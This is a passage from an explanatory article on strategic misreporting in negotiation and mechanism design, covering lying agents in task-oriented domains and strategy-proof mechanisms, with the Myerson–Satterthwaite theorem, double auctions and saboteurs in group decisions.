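The next table gives Zlotkin and Rosenschein's results for two agents. It lists the lies that benefit the liar in at least some cases, though the last row needs a correction.

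| Type of deal | Subadditive work | Concave work | Modular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden |
| Mixed | Hidden, decoy, and phantom if unpunished | Hidden | Hidden |
| All-or-nothing | Decoy, and phantom if unpunished | None | None |

Contrary to the last row, hiding a task can benefit the liar under all-or-nothing deals if the liar has more work than the other agent. Suppose A has letters for a distant village, a round trip of 8 units, and for two nearby streets, 2 units each. B has letters only for the same two streets, and all three places lie in different directions. Alone, A would walk 12 units and B 4. One postman could deliver everything in 12, so each should save 2. The formula gives A a probability of 5/6 of doing the whole round, so A walks 10 units on average.

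If A hides his letter for one of the streets, his probability of walking the joint round falls to 3/4, so he walks 9 units of it on average. With probability 1/4 he makes a separate 2-unit trip to deliver the hidden letter, which brings his average to 9.5. He saves 2.5 units instead of 2, and B saves 1 instead of 2.

In both hidden-letter examples, the lie reduces A's expected share of the joint round by half the cost of the hidden letter, but A bears that cost in full whenever B does the round. A therefore gains from the lie if A is still more likely than B to do the round, which was true in this example but not on the ring. The 1996 proof holds if the liar has no more work than the other agent, but one of its inequalities reverses if the liar has more. Since this example is modular, the exception applies to all three classes.

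Other mixed deals can reward hiding a letter even when the agents have equal work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured in 1989 that no undetectable lie would benefit the liar under mixed deals, but their 1996 paper gives a counterexample. Six addresses each require a separate 2-unit round trip. A and B both have letters for four of the addresses, and each has a letter for one of the other two, so each would save 4 units by being honest. A hides his letter for one of the shared addresses. The agents may then agree to split the addresses into a small bundle, containing that address and A's own, and a large bundle with the other four. A gets the small bundle with probability 3/4, in which case he has to visit the hidden address for B anyway and can deliver his own letter without an extra trip. Overall, A saves 4.5 units on average and B saves 3.

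### Phantom letters and decoys

A postman can seem unavailable for other work by claiming to have a phantom letter, one that doesn't exist. Suppose two postmen both have letters for the same two addresses, one that takes 4 units to visit and one that takes 2. They agree to visit one address each and toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each saves 3 units on average compared with visiting both.

A then falsely claims to have another letter for a place 3 units beyond the nearer address. Visiting it would take 8 units, more than B needs for all his own letters, so B will not go there. Under pure deals, A gets the imaginary letter together with the letters for the nearer address, which is on the way. A walks only as far as the nearer address and turns back. A saves 4 units and B saves 2.

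B cannot catch A's lie about the phantom letter, because he never has to handle it. Under all-or-nothing deals, however, B will sometimes have to deliver everything and will then ask A for a letter that does not exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that for subadditive work, any phantom task has some chance of discovery under mixed deals too, so a large enough penalty makes the lie unprofitable.

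A decoy passes this kind of inspection because postman A can hand over a real letter. In one example, A's letters require a round of 6 units and postman B's require a round of 4, but one postman could deliver everything in 7. If both are honest, A does the joint round with probability 9/14, and each saves 1.5 units on average.

A now writes a decoy letter to an address that is on the way in his own 6-unit round but would add 2 units to the joint round. The joint round appears to take 9 units, and A's probability of doing it falls to 11/18. If A does it, he skips the decoy and walks only 7 units, but if B does it, B walks all 9. On average, A saves about 1.72 units and B saves only 0.5. Their joint saving falls from 3 units to about 2.22 because B sometimes delivers the unneeded letter.

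If A had not written the letter, B would discover the lie with probability 7/18, or about 39%. A gains only about 0.22 units from the lie, so a fine equivalent to 0.6 units of walking would make it unprofitable if the deal otherwise went ahead. However, no fine for missing letters would deter the decoy.

A needs little information to use a decoy safely. In the formula for $p$, a longer joint round brings the odds closer to even, which helps whoever was more likely to do the work. A therefore only has to know that his own letters would take longer to deliver than B's, not where B's letters are going. He then chooses a decoy on his own route so that his apparent cost stays the same. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that such a lie may help him and can never hurt him. If B had more work than A, the same decoy could raise A's share of the work.

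This trick requires work that is subadditive but not concave. If the work is concave, a decoy adds at least as much to A's apparent cost as to the cost of the joint round. The deal then appears to save at least as much as it would without the decoy, and B gets half of any increase. B therefore does at least as well as with an honest partner, and A gains nothing from the lie.

### Understating what a goal is worth

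The postmen never get in each other's way, but other agents may have goals that interfere. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* studies cases in which one agent's actions can help or block another. Even when two such agents work together, each may face a higher cost than it would without the other present. They may still cooperate if their goals matter enough to them, so a deal now also depends on each goal's worth, which is the highest cost an agent would accept to achieve it.

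Two robot arms, A and B, are moving blocks on a table with three slots. Picking up a block and putting it down cost 1 unit each. A white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2, and two gray blocks are stacked in slot 3. A wants the white block on top of another block in slot 2, and B wants the black block on top of another block in slot 1. Either arm could achieve its own goal alone for 2 units by using the other's block as a base. To achieve both goals, they have to move the gray blocks first to serve as bases. The whole job then costs 8 units, which they can split into parts costing 6 and 2.

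Suppose A's goal is worth 3 units of work to it and B's is worth 6. Together the goals are worth 9 units and take 8 to achieve, so the deal produces a surplus of 1. The Nash rule gives each agent half of this surplus by having A do the smaller part of the work with probability 7/8 and the larger part with probability 1/8. On average, A does 2.5 units of work and B does 5.5. B does more because it is willing to do more, even though the two arms are in the same physical position.

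B can therefore pay less by pretending to care less. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the reported worths, B's average cost is

$$4 + \frac{w_B - w_A}{2}$$

as long as both still appear to gain from the deal. If B understates its worth by half a unit, it saves a quarter of a unit and A pays a quarter more.

| Worth B reports | Chance that B does the expensive part | B pays | A pays | B's true gain | A's true gain |
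|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the truth) | 7/8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 13/16 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If B reports less than 5, the reported worths add up to less than the cost of the job, so the agents have no acceptable deal that achieves both goals. The same happens if each agent understates its worth by 0.6. They lose the surplus because both lied, though either lie alone would have succeeded.

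Zlotkin and Rosenschein try two rules for agents whose goals are public but whose worths are private. Both have trouble when neither goal is worth pursuing alone but both are worth pursuing together. The strict rule cancels the negotiation if both agents report worths below the cost of working alone, so they miss a deal that would benefit both. The tolerant rule lets them continue, but an agent that can guess the other's worth then does better by understating its own. Neither rule gives agents a reason to report their true worths.

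### Lying about the goal itself

An agent can also claim to have an easier goal than its real one. In another example with blocks, achieving its goal alone would cost each agent 8 units. Together they can achieve both goals for a total of 8, again divided into parts that cost 6 and 2. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who does which part, and each saves 4 units on average.

A wants the black block in slot 2, on a gray block that rests on the table. Suppose A claims that any block would do as the base. This easier goal would take A only 2 units of work alone, so A can refuse to do more than the smaller part of the joint plan, and B has to do the rest. A saves 6 units and B saves 2.

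In the hidden letter example, A still had a delivery to make, but here A has nothing left to do, because the only arrangement that satisfies both B's real goal and A's false one also satisfies A's real goal. Lotteries therefore do not deter this lie. A gains from it under every type of deal that Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider, and they found no rule for such settings that makes honesty each agent's best strategy when goals are private. To use the lie safely, though, A has to know enough about B's goal to predict where the blocks will end up.

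Even agents with incompatible goals can lie profitably. Suppose A wants to reverse one stack of blocks and leave a second stack alone, while B wants the opposite. Achieving either goal would take one agent 8 units of work alone, but only 2 units each if both work on it. They can toss a coin and both work on the winner's goal, which gives each an average gain of 2. If A falsely claims that it would also accept another arrangement that it could reach alone for 6 units, it appears to gain less from winning, so the bargaining rule compensates by raising its chance of winning from 1/2 to 4/7. A's average gain rises to about 2.57, and B's falls to about 1.43.

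### More than two agents

Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the theory of shared tasks to any number of agents in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*. They find that the same kinds of lie can benefit the liar in the same cases as with two agents. The exception for hidden letters also holds. Suppose a liar hides a letter for an address that requires a separate trip and that another agent has to visit anyway. Under all-or-nothing deals, the lie benefits the liar whenever the liar still has more than an equal chance of doing all the work, which means a chance above 1/5 with five agents.

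The results on lying assume that all the agents stay in one group, which may not be in everyone's interest. In one example, two postmen have letters for the same two addresses and would each walk 8 units alone. A third has to go somewhere else, which takes 6 units. Together they save 8 units, and the Nash rule gives each of them a third of that, or about 2.67. But the third postman contributes nothing to the saving, so even if everyone is truthful, the other two could leave him out and save 4 units each.

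## Mechanisms in which lying does not pay, and what they cost

Strategy-proof mechanisms exist for dividing goods, spending a budget and trading, although Zlotkin and Rosenschein found none for agents with private goals. Each of these mechanisms removes the reward for lying but gives up something that an efficient rule would deliver if everyone were honest.

### Random dictatorship

One way is to draw lots and let the winner decide. If A wins with probability $p$, Stuart_Armstrong writes the result as

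$$p\,U_A + (1-p)\,U_B$$

where $U_A$ is the outcome A likes best and $U_B$ the one B likes best. A's report affects only the first term. It determines what happens if A wins, so A can do no better than name his true favourite.

In the 100-unit example, the winner takes everything. Each party has an even chance of winning and so expects 50 units, which means that risk-neutral parties do as well as they would under an even split. Risk-averse parties do worse. If both have square-root utility, the winner's utility is 10 and the loser's is zero, so each has an expected utility of 5. An even split would give each of them $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. Each would also get a utility of 5 if half the units were destroyed and the rest were split evenly, 25 each.

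### Giving each voter part of the budget

When a group splits a budget, a rule can divide control of the money among its members instead of drawing lots. Aziz and colleagues list two strategy-proof rules for voters who approve or reject each project.

Under the utilitarian bargaining rule, voters could exaggerate how much they value a project. They cannot do so on a yes-or-no ballot, where the utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to the project with the most supporters. This outcome is efficient, but if 51 voters want a park and 49 want a library, the library's supporters get nothing.

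The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter an equal share of the budget and spends it on whichever of her approved projects has the most supporters overall, splitting it if there is a tie. Every voter gets something, but the rule can waste money. Suppose five voters approve of {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {a}, respectively. Project a has three supporters and the others have two each, so the rule gives 60% of the budget to a, 20% to b, and 10% each to c and d. Moving the money from c and d equally to a and b would raise the fifth voter's payoff from 60% to 70% without changing the other four payoffs.

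By Brandl and colleagues' theorem, every strategy-proof rule for such votes must sometimes either waste money or leave a voter with nothing.

### Posted prices

In the buyer–seller example, where the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a third party can post a price before either side reports anything. The buyer and seller trade at that price if both accept it, and otherwise do not trade. Neither can change the price, so a false report can only cause a party to miss a trade it wanted or make one it did not want.

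At a price of 1/2, the buyer and the seller each accept half of the time, so they trade with probability 1/4. When they trade, the buyer's value averages 3/4 and the seller's cost averages 1/4, for an average gain of 1/2. The expected joint gain is therefore 1/8, which is 75% of the 1/6 that full efficiency would yield. In this example, a price of $p$ yields an expected gain of $p(1-p)/2$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$.

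Some of the lost trades are valuable. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.45 and a seller with a cost of 0.05 do not trade, because the buyer refuses to pay the posted price of 1/2. The posted price therefore keeps less value than the equilibrium in which both parties lie, which keeps 27/32. But it protects an honest party better, since each side gains 1/16 (0.063) on average, compared with 0.037 for an honest party facing the best uninformed liar at the midpoint price.

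### Payments from outside

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments make honesty the best strategy without losing any trades. In the simplest version, a buyer and a seller trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost. The buyer then pays the reported cost, and the seller receives the reported value.

If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.9. Each gains 0.6, the whole gain from the trade. A party's own report affects only whether they trade, and an honest report produces a trade exactly when that party would profit from it. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter, explains that a second-price auction works for the same reason. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below one's true value cannot lower the price.

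Each party receives the whole gain, but the trade creates it only once, so somebody else has to supply the missing 0.6. Ausubel and colleagues show that the expected subsidy for a buyer and a seller equals the entire expected gain from trade, which is 1/6 here. Even a subsidy this large may not make people completely honest. Parco and Murphy's players received a bonus that created these same payoffs, and they still shaded many of their reports.

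The parties could fund the subsidy themselves by each paying a fixed entrance fee. The fee would not depend on their reports, so it would give them no reason to lie. A fee of 1/12 each would cover the average subsidy. Before learning their values, both would agree to pay, because each would expect 1/6 from the mechanism and keep 1/12 after the fee. But a buyer who already knows his value $v$ expects $v^2/2$ before the fee, so he would stay away if $v$ were below about 0.41.

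### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

No cleverer scheme of fees and payments solves this problem. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who are indifferent to risk and each know only their own valuation of an item. The valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. Trade may be worthwhile, but it is not certain to be. No mechanism can then have all four of these properties:

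- The parties trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- All the money the buyer pays goes to the seller, and none comes from outside.
- Honesty is each party's best strategy on average, if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation.

Posted prices give up efficiency, and Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments give up budget balance. If the parties must commit before they learn their valuations, a mechanism can be efficient, balance its budget and make honest reporting an equilibrium. The trade-off also depends on uncertainty about whether trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is at least 0.6 and the seller's cost is at most 0.4, a posted price of 1/2 is efficient.

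The third property is weaker than strategy-proofness, which makes the theorem stronger. The theorem also covers mechanisms in which everybody lies in equilibrium, because a program could collect honest reports and submit the equilibrium lies for the parties. This would produce the same results without giving them a reason to lie to the program.

The same reasoning explains why, in the uniform example, no mechanism with the last three properties can keep more than 27/32 of the value. A buyer whose value is slightly above $v$ could copy the report of a buyer with value $v$, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain a little more from each trade. To keep him honest, the mechanism must leave him at least that much more than it leaves the buyer with value $v$. Each trade between a buyer with value $v$ and a seller with cost $c$ therefore adds to what the mechanism must leave to all buyers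 with higher values, who are a fraction $1 - v$ of buyers, and to all sellers with lower costs, who are a fraction $c$ of sellers.

On average, then, a trade must leave the parties $(1 - v) + c$, but it produces only $v - c$. Without a subsidy, production must cover the requirement. This gives a condition that Myerson and Satterthwaite derived and that Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, state for general distributions. For the uniform case it reduces to

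$$\text{average of } (v - c) \text{ over all trades} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If every worthwhile trade happens, the average gain per trade is only 1/3. Dropping the least valuable trades raises this average with the smallest loss of total gain. If the parties trade only when the gain is at least $t$, the average is $(1 + 2t)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $t = 1/4$. They then trade with probability 9/32, for an expected joint gain of 9/64, or 27/32 of the 1/6 expected when every worthwhile trade happens. Trades at a posted price also gain 1/2 on average, but they happen with probability only 1/4.

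A mechanism that reaches this limit does not protect an honest party from a well-informed liar. In the version with a program, the parties trade at $(v + c)/3 + 1/6$ if the reported gain is at least 1/4. If the value is 0.9 and the cost is 0.3, honest reports lead to a price of about 0.57. A buyer who knew the seller's cost could report a value of 0.55 and pay 0.45.

Liu and colleagues prove that when the valuations are independent, the best mechanism of this kind always keeps at least half of the possible gains from trade, but that for some distributions it keeps barely more than half.

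### Is every strategy-proof rule a random dictatorship?

Armstrong conjectured that the only strategy-proof bargaining rules are variants of random dictatorship. If the conjecture covers mechanisms for trade, posted prices are a counterexample, because neither party chooses the price and either can prevent the trade.

Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved in 1987 that posted prices, including prices chosen at random, are the only mechanisms for two-party trade that are strategy-proof, voluntary and exactly balanced, meaning that the seller receives what the buyer pays. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) gives a short argument that covers mechanisms without lotteries. If the seller could change the trading price by changing her report while the buyer's stayed the same, she would pick whichever report brought the highest price, so in a strategy-proof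 mechanism the price cannot depend on her report. By the same argument, it cannot depend on the buyer's. Because the buyer pays the same price that the seller receives, that price depends on neither report and has to be fixed in advance.

The right to refuse separates this result from Armstrong's conjecture. If a buyer won the right to dictate, he would take the item for nothing, and a seller with a cost of 0.3 would end up 0.3 worse off than with no deal. Hagerty and Rogerson's premises exclude that outcome. If the seller can refuse, she still has no reason to lie, but the buyer has to make her an offer, and his best offer depends on what he believes about her cost.

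Even without a right to refuse, Armstrong's conjecture omits an efficiency condition, that the parties never end up with an outcome both would exchange for some other definite one. Adding this condition would bring the conjecture much closer to a result Gibbard proved in 1977. According to *Mechanism Design*, he showed that a random voting rule is strategy-proof only if it mixes two kinds of rule, those under which a single voter determines the outcome and those under which only two outcomes are possible. A posted price is an example of the second kind, since the only outcomes are a trade at that price and no trade. It can fail the efficiency condition because both parties may prefer a third outcome, such as a trade at another price. A random dictator always meets the condition.

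Requiring the buyer's payment to equal what the seller receives can also reduce the gains from trade. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies mechanisms that may charge the buyer more than they pay the seller and destroy the difference. Without lotteries, this is purely wasteful. With lotteries, separate prices for the two sides allow trades that no single price could produce. For some distributions of the parties' values, both parties gain many times more than they could from any posted price, even after counting the destroyed money. But Babaioff and colleagues also prove that these mechanisms cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the possible gains across all distributions.

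### How much a posted price guarantees

A third party who knows the distributions of $v$ and $c$ can choose the best price for those distributions. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this price achieves at least 73.8% of the greatest possible welfare if the valuations are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Another team independently reached the same figure. Earlier work had placed the best possible guarantee between 72.9% and 73.8%.

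Welfare here means the value of the item to whoever ends up with it, so it counts what the item was already worth to the seller. That makes the guarantee look more generous than it is. In the uniform example, a price of 1/2 achieves about 94% of the possible welfare but only 75% of the gains from trade. Across all distributions, posted prices guarantee no fixed fraction of the gains. Lin and colleagues calculate how the guarantee shrinks as the possible gains become small compared with what the seller already has:

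| Possible gains, relative to the item's average value to the seller | Gains the best price is sure to keep |
|---|---|
| Equal | 54% |
| One tenth | 36% |
| One hundredth | 26% |

The hard cases combine sellers whose costs vary widely with a buyer who usually places an ordinary value on the item but has a tiny chance of valuing it enormously. A low price excludes the sellers with high costs, and a high price excludes the buyer unless they have the rare high value.

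Fixed prices do better in less extreme markets. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) credits Preston McAfee with showing that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, any fixed price between those medians keeps at least half of the possible gains from trade.

Dobzinski and Shaulker get slightly more welfare, 74.6%, by letting the buyer make a single offer at or above a minimum price, but only the seller has a strategy that is best whatever the other side does.

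### Withholding part of the goods

Without money, a mechanism can charge a party in goods. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, propose the partial allocation mechanism. It first finds the division $x^*$ that the Nash rule would choose. For each party $i$, it then finds the division $x^*_{-i}$ that the rule would choose if that party were absent. Party $i$ receives only a fraction $f_i$ of its share under $x^*$, and the mechanism discards the rest:

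$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*_{-i})}$$

Here $v_j$ is the value that party $j$ reports for its share. The more a party's presence costs the others, the more it loses.

This makes honesty best for A because his true value for his share, multiplied by $f_A$, equals the product of everyone's values divided by a number he cannot affect. He therefore wants the division with the highest product, which the Nash rule chooses if he reports his true values.

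A values the painting and the clock at 50 points each, while B values them at 80 and 20. The Nash rule gives A the clock and B the painting. Without A, B would get both items, worth 100 points to her instead of 80, so A keeps 80% of the clock. By the same calculation, B keeps half of the painting. Each ends up with 40 points. If A repeats his earlier lie and reports 79 and 21, the Nash rule gives him a share worth about 68 points by his true values, but he keeps only 51% of it, which leaves him with about 35 points.

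With two parties of equal standing, each is guaranteed at least half of its Nash share. The guarantee falls as the number of parties grows, but never below $1/e$, about 37%. Cole and colleagues also prove that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee two parties more than 3/4 of their Nash shares, or large groups much more than half.

With two parties, simply splitting every object evenly is also strategy-proof and also guarantees half. In this example it gives both parties 50 points, so both would prefer it to partial allocation. Partial allocation does better when the parties want different things. If A valued the clock at 95 and B valued the painting at 95, each would keep about 90 points instead of 50. In a large group whose members all want different objects, partial allocation discards nothing, while an even split would give each member only a small fraction of the object she wants.

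The mechanism requires that half a bundle be worth half as much as the whole. A party with a fixed cost does not meet this condition, so the proof does not cover A's invented cost of 98 units. A party who can also redraw the boundaries between goods, as in cake cutting, may gain from lying too. Bei and colleagues show that such a party could multiply its payoff by at least 1.44 in the worst case, but that choosing the discarded portions at random removes the incentive to lie.

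### Partial protection

A mechanism can also discard less than partial allocation does, while leaving a smaller incentive to lie than the Nash rule. Bei and colleagues raise each fraction $f_i$ to a power $c$ between 0 and 1. No liar can then multiply its payoff by more than $2^{1-c}$, and everyone keeps at least $e^{-c}$ of its Nash share. Setting $c = 0$ gives the Nash rule, with its incentive ratio of 2, and $c = 1$ gives partial allocation. At $c = 1/2$, a liar can multiply its payoff by at most about 1.41, and everyone keeps at least about 61% of its Nash share. Bei and colleagues prove that no mechanism without lotteries can hold liars to that limit and guarantee everyone more than 71%.

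The next table applies these mechanisms to the painting and the clock.

| Mechanism | A honest: A gets | A honest: B gets | A lies: A gets | A lies: B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule | 50 | 80 | 68.4 | 50.6 |
| Halfway, $c = 1/2$ | 44.7 | 56.6 | 48.6 | 35.8 |
| Partial allocation | 40 | 40 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Even split of each object | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The halfway mechanism cuts A's gain from this lie from 37% to 9%. But B gets more under the Nash rule when A lies than under partial allocation when he is honest. Partial allocation also does not protect her if A lies anyway, out of confusion or spite.

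Full protection is therefore worthwhile only if it loses less than a liar could otherwise take. It is not worthwhile for B in the painting and clock example. In the 100-unit example, however, a false cost can leave her with one unit under the Nash rule, but a fixed even split would guarantee her 50. In the buyer–seller example, a fully informed buyer can take the seller's entire gain at the midpoint price, whereas a posted price of 1/2 leaves the seller three quarters of what she would get if everyone were honest.

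## One liar or saboteur among many parties

When two parties bargain, neither can get anything without the other's consent. In a larger group, the others may be able to trade without the liar, as in a market, and then he has little power. But if a deal needs his consent, he may be able to take far more from a large group than from a single partner.

### One trader in a large market

In a double auction, buyers and sellers of identical items submit sealed reports of their values and costs. Suppose there are $m$ buyers who each want one item and $m$ sellers who each have one. The auctioneer ranks all $2m$ reports and sets the price halfway between the middle two. Buyers who reported more than the price trade with sellers who reported less. The earlier game with one buyer and one seller is the case $m = 1$.

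A buyer who gets an item affects the price only if his report is one of the two in the middle. In a two-party trade it always is, but in a crowd other people's reports usually set the price. Suppose that values and costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that everyone else is honest. If a buyer with value $v$ raises his report $b$ slightly, he wins a few more trades, each worth $v - b$ to him, but he pays half of the increase whenever his report helps set the price. At his best report the two effects balance:

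$$v - b = \frac{b}{2m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{2m}{2m+1}\,v$$

The table shows the effects of this lie, averaged over all possible values and costs. The last column gives the gain for a buyer who knows everyone else's report and bids just enough to get an item.

| Traders on each side | Best understatement | Liar's gain | Average loss per honest trader | Liar's gain with full knowledge |
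|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 10% |

With ten traders on each side, an uninformed liar gains almost nothing and barely affects the others. Even a fully informed liar gains only 10%, because he can push the price down only as far as the next report.

The result is similar if everyone lies. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proves that in any equilibrium each trader misreports by at most an amount of order $1/m$, and that the inefficiency is of order $1/m^2$. Doubling the number of traders therefore halves the limit on misreporting and cuts the limit on lost value to a quarter. The loss shrinks faster because small lies prevent only low-value trades. If everyone misreports by about $1/m$, roughly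 one worthwhile trade in $m$ fails, and each failed trade would have gained only about $1/m$. *The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) had already shown the $1/m$ limit on misreporting in a similar auction.

In a large market, preventing these lies can reduce efficiency more than tolerating them. A working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares the double auction with a strategy-proof fixed price, whose inefficiency is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. The fixed price is inefficient because the numbers of willing buyers and sellers usually differ. With 100 traders on each side and a fixed price of 1/2, about 50 buyers and 50 sellers want to trade, but the two numbers typically differ by five or six, and the extra traders cannot trade.

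### Strategy-proofness in the large

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a standard for mechanisms, such as the double auction, in which the incentive to lie shrinks as the market grows. A mechanism meets the standard if honesty is best for anyone who treats its prices as beyond their control. These can be ordinary prices or similar statistics, such as those that determine who gets into a popular school.

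This standard is weaker than strategy-proofness in two ways. First, honesty only has to be approximately best, with the possible gain from lying shrinking toward zero as the market grows. Second, Azevedo and Budish judge a lie by its average result over the reports others might plausibly make, while strategy-proofness requires honesty to be best against every possible set of reports.

One trader gains little by lying in a large double auction, because a trader who cannot move the price can only lose by misreporting. The same is true in a Fisher market with many small buyers, since their budgets are fixed and nobody's report has much effect on prices. But in an auction where every winner pays their own bid, a bidder can still gain a lot by lying, however many others take part. Suppose thousands of people bid for identical items and any bid above 50 wins. A bidder who values an item at 80 gains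 nothing by bidding 80, but gains nearly 30 by bidding just over 50.

In the budget votes that Aziz and colleagues studied, the Nash rule's incentive ratio stays at 2 even in a very large group. A liar can reach that worst case only if the other voters' preferences fit a particular pattern and the liar knows it.

### When everyone must agree

Suppose ten parties can divide 100 units, but only if all ten consent. If everyone is honest, the three standard rules give each party 10 units. If A falsely claims that any deal would cost him 90 units, only 10 units of gain appear to remain, and the rules give each party one. A ends up with 91 units, including 90 for the false cost, and the others get one each. The lie multiplies his payoff by 9.1, whereas with two parties it could at most double it. With $n$ parties, the factor can approach $n$, because an honest A would get only $1/n$ of the total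 but can still block the whole deal.

A loses this power if the others can make a deal without him. If the other nine could divide 95 units on their own, they would do better to leave him out than to give him more than five.

Leaving someone out is harder when a project benefits everyone, whether or not they pay. Suppose ten neighbours are considering street lighting that costs 4 units and is worth 0.5 to each of them. They build it if their reported benefits cover the cost, which they share in proportion to those reports. If all are honest, each pays 0.4 and gains 0.1. If one neighbour reports no benefit, he pays nothing and gains 0.5, while the others each pay about 0.44 and gain about 0.06. If two do this, the other eight each pay 0.5 and gain nothing. If three do, the reported benefits total only 3.5, so the lighting isn't built.

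Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a group making a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each member privately knows what a yes would be worth to them. They prove that if these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability of an efficient yes tends to zero as the group grows, whatever scheme of payments the group uses. This contradicts the Coase theorem, which asserts that bargaining always leads to the efficient outcome.

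The reasoning resembles the argument for the 27/32 limit on trade between a buyer and a seller. Suppose each neighbour's benefit $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lighting costs 0.4 per person. After leaving the neighbours enough to keep them honest, the mechanism can collect on average only

$$v - (1 - v) = 2v - 1$$

from a neighbour with benefit $v$. To cover the cost, this must average at least 0.4 per person whenever they build, so the average benefit in those cases must be at least 0.7. In a large group, the average benefit is almost always close to 0.5. This is enough to make the project worthwhile, but not enough to pay for it voluntarily.

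| Neighbours | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Highest possible chance that they fund it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 5 | 78% | 15% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Less than one in a billion |

Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows the project is worthwhile, yet the chance that it is approved tends to zero as the number of parties grows.

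The group can avoid the problem by giving up unanimity. If a majority could impose an equal tax of 0.4, a large group would almost certainly build the lighting, and one false vote would rarely change the result. But the 40% of neighbours with benefits below 0.4 would pay more than they gained. Excluding people who do not pay also works for some projects. If a swimming pool costs 0.2 per person and the benefits are distributed as before, an entrance fee of 0.3 raises about 0.21 per person in a large group. The 30% who would not pay the fee are kept out, even though letting them swim might cost nothing.

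### Leaving a liar out of the coalition

In many negotiations, some of the parties can form a coalition and make a deal without the rest, so a liar risks being excluded as well as having the deal fail. Van Beest and colleagues (2011) conclude from three experiments on coalition bargaining that secrecy and deception can backfire. This fits the difference between a market and a group that must agree unanimously, since a bargainer who can be replaced has less to gain from a tough claim.

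Belmonte, Conejo and colleagues (2005), in *Experiments on robustness and deception in a coalition formation model*, tested a method for software agents to form groups, share tasks and divide the profit. Some agents failed, and others misled their partners to earn more. The researchers judged that the method coped acceptably, but agents might find more profitable lies than the ones tested.

### Liars and saboteurs

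A liar wants a deal on better terms, so he has a reason to stop before his demands destroy it, while a saboteur secretly wants no deal. For example, a company that profits from the lack of an industry standard might join the talks to prevent one. If it admitted this, the others could continue without it, so it attends the meetings and finds something wrong with every proposal.

A strategy-proof mechanism offers little protection against a saboteur. If every party may refuse, he can get the outcome he wants, no deal, by refusing. At a posted price, for instance, a saboteur looks exactly like an honest buyer who values the item at less than the price.

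Voting rules limit this power by letting a deal pass without everyone's support. Suppose five parties vote on a proposed deal, and each honest party independently finds it acceptable with probability 0.9. If four votes are enough, the deal passes unless at least two parties refuse. If all five are honest, the probability is

$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.92$$

The rule allows one refusal, so if one of the five parties is a saboteur who always refuses, the four honest parties must all accept. If each accepts independently with probability 0.9, this happens with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66.

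| Votes needed out of five | Chance of passing, all honest | Chance of passing, one saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 95% |
| 4 | 92% | 66% |
| 5 | 59% | 0% |

A group that expects one saboteur can therefore lower the threshold to three votes, but three parties can then impose a deal on two others who have honest reasons to refuse it.

A larger group can reduce a saboteur's effect even if the required fraction of votes stays the same. If 40 of 50 parties must agree, one saboteur lowers the chance of passing only from 99% to 98%. *Fault tolerance in large games* proves that some broad classes of large games are similarly resilient to players who behave irrationally, although games in general are not guaranteed to be.

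### Mechanisms that tolerate a faulty party

Strategy-proofness also guarantees nothing about the outcome for other parties when one party acts against its own interest. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) illustrates this with a second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. Suppose three bidders value an item at 50, 60 and 70. If the first bids 100, he wins, pays 70 and loses 20. The third bidder values the item most but does not get it, despite bidding honestly.

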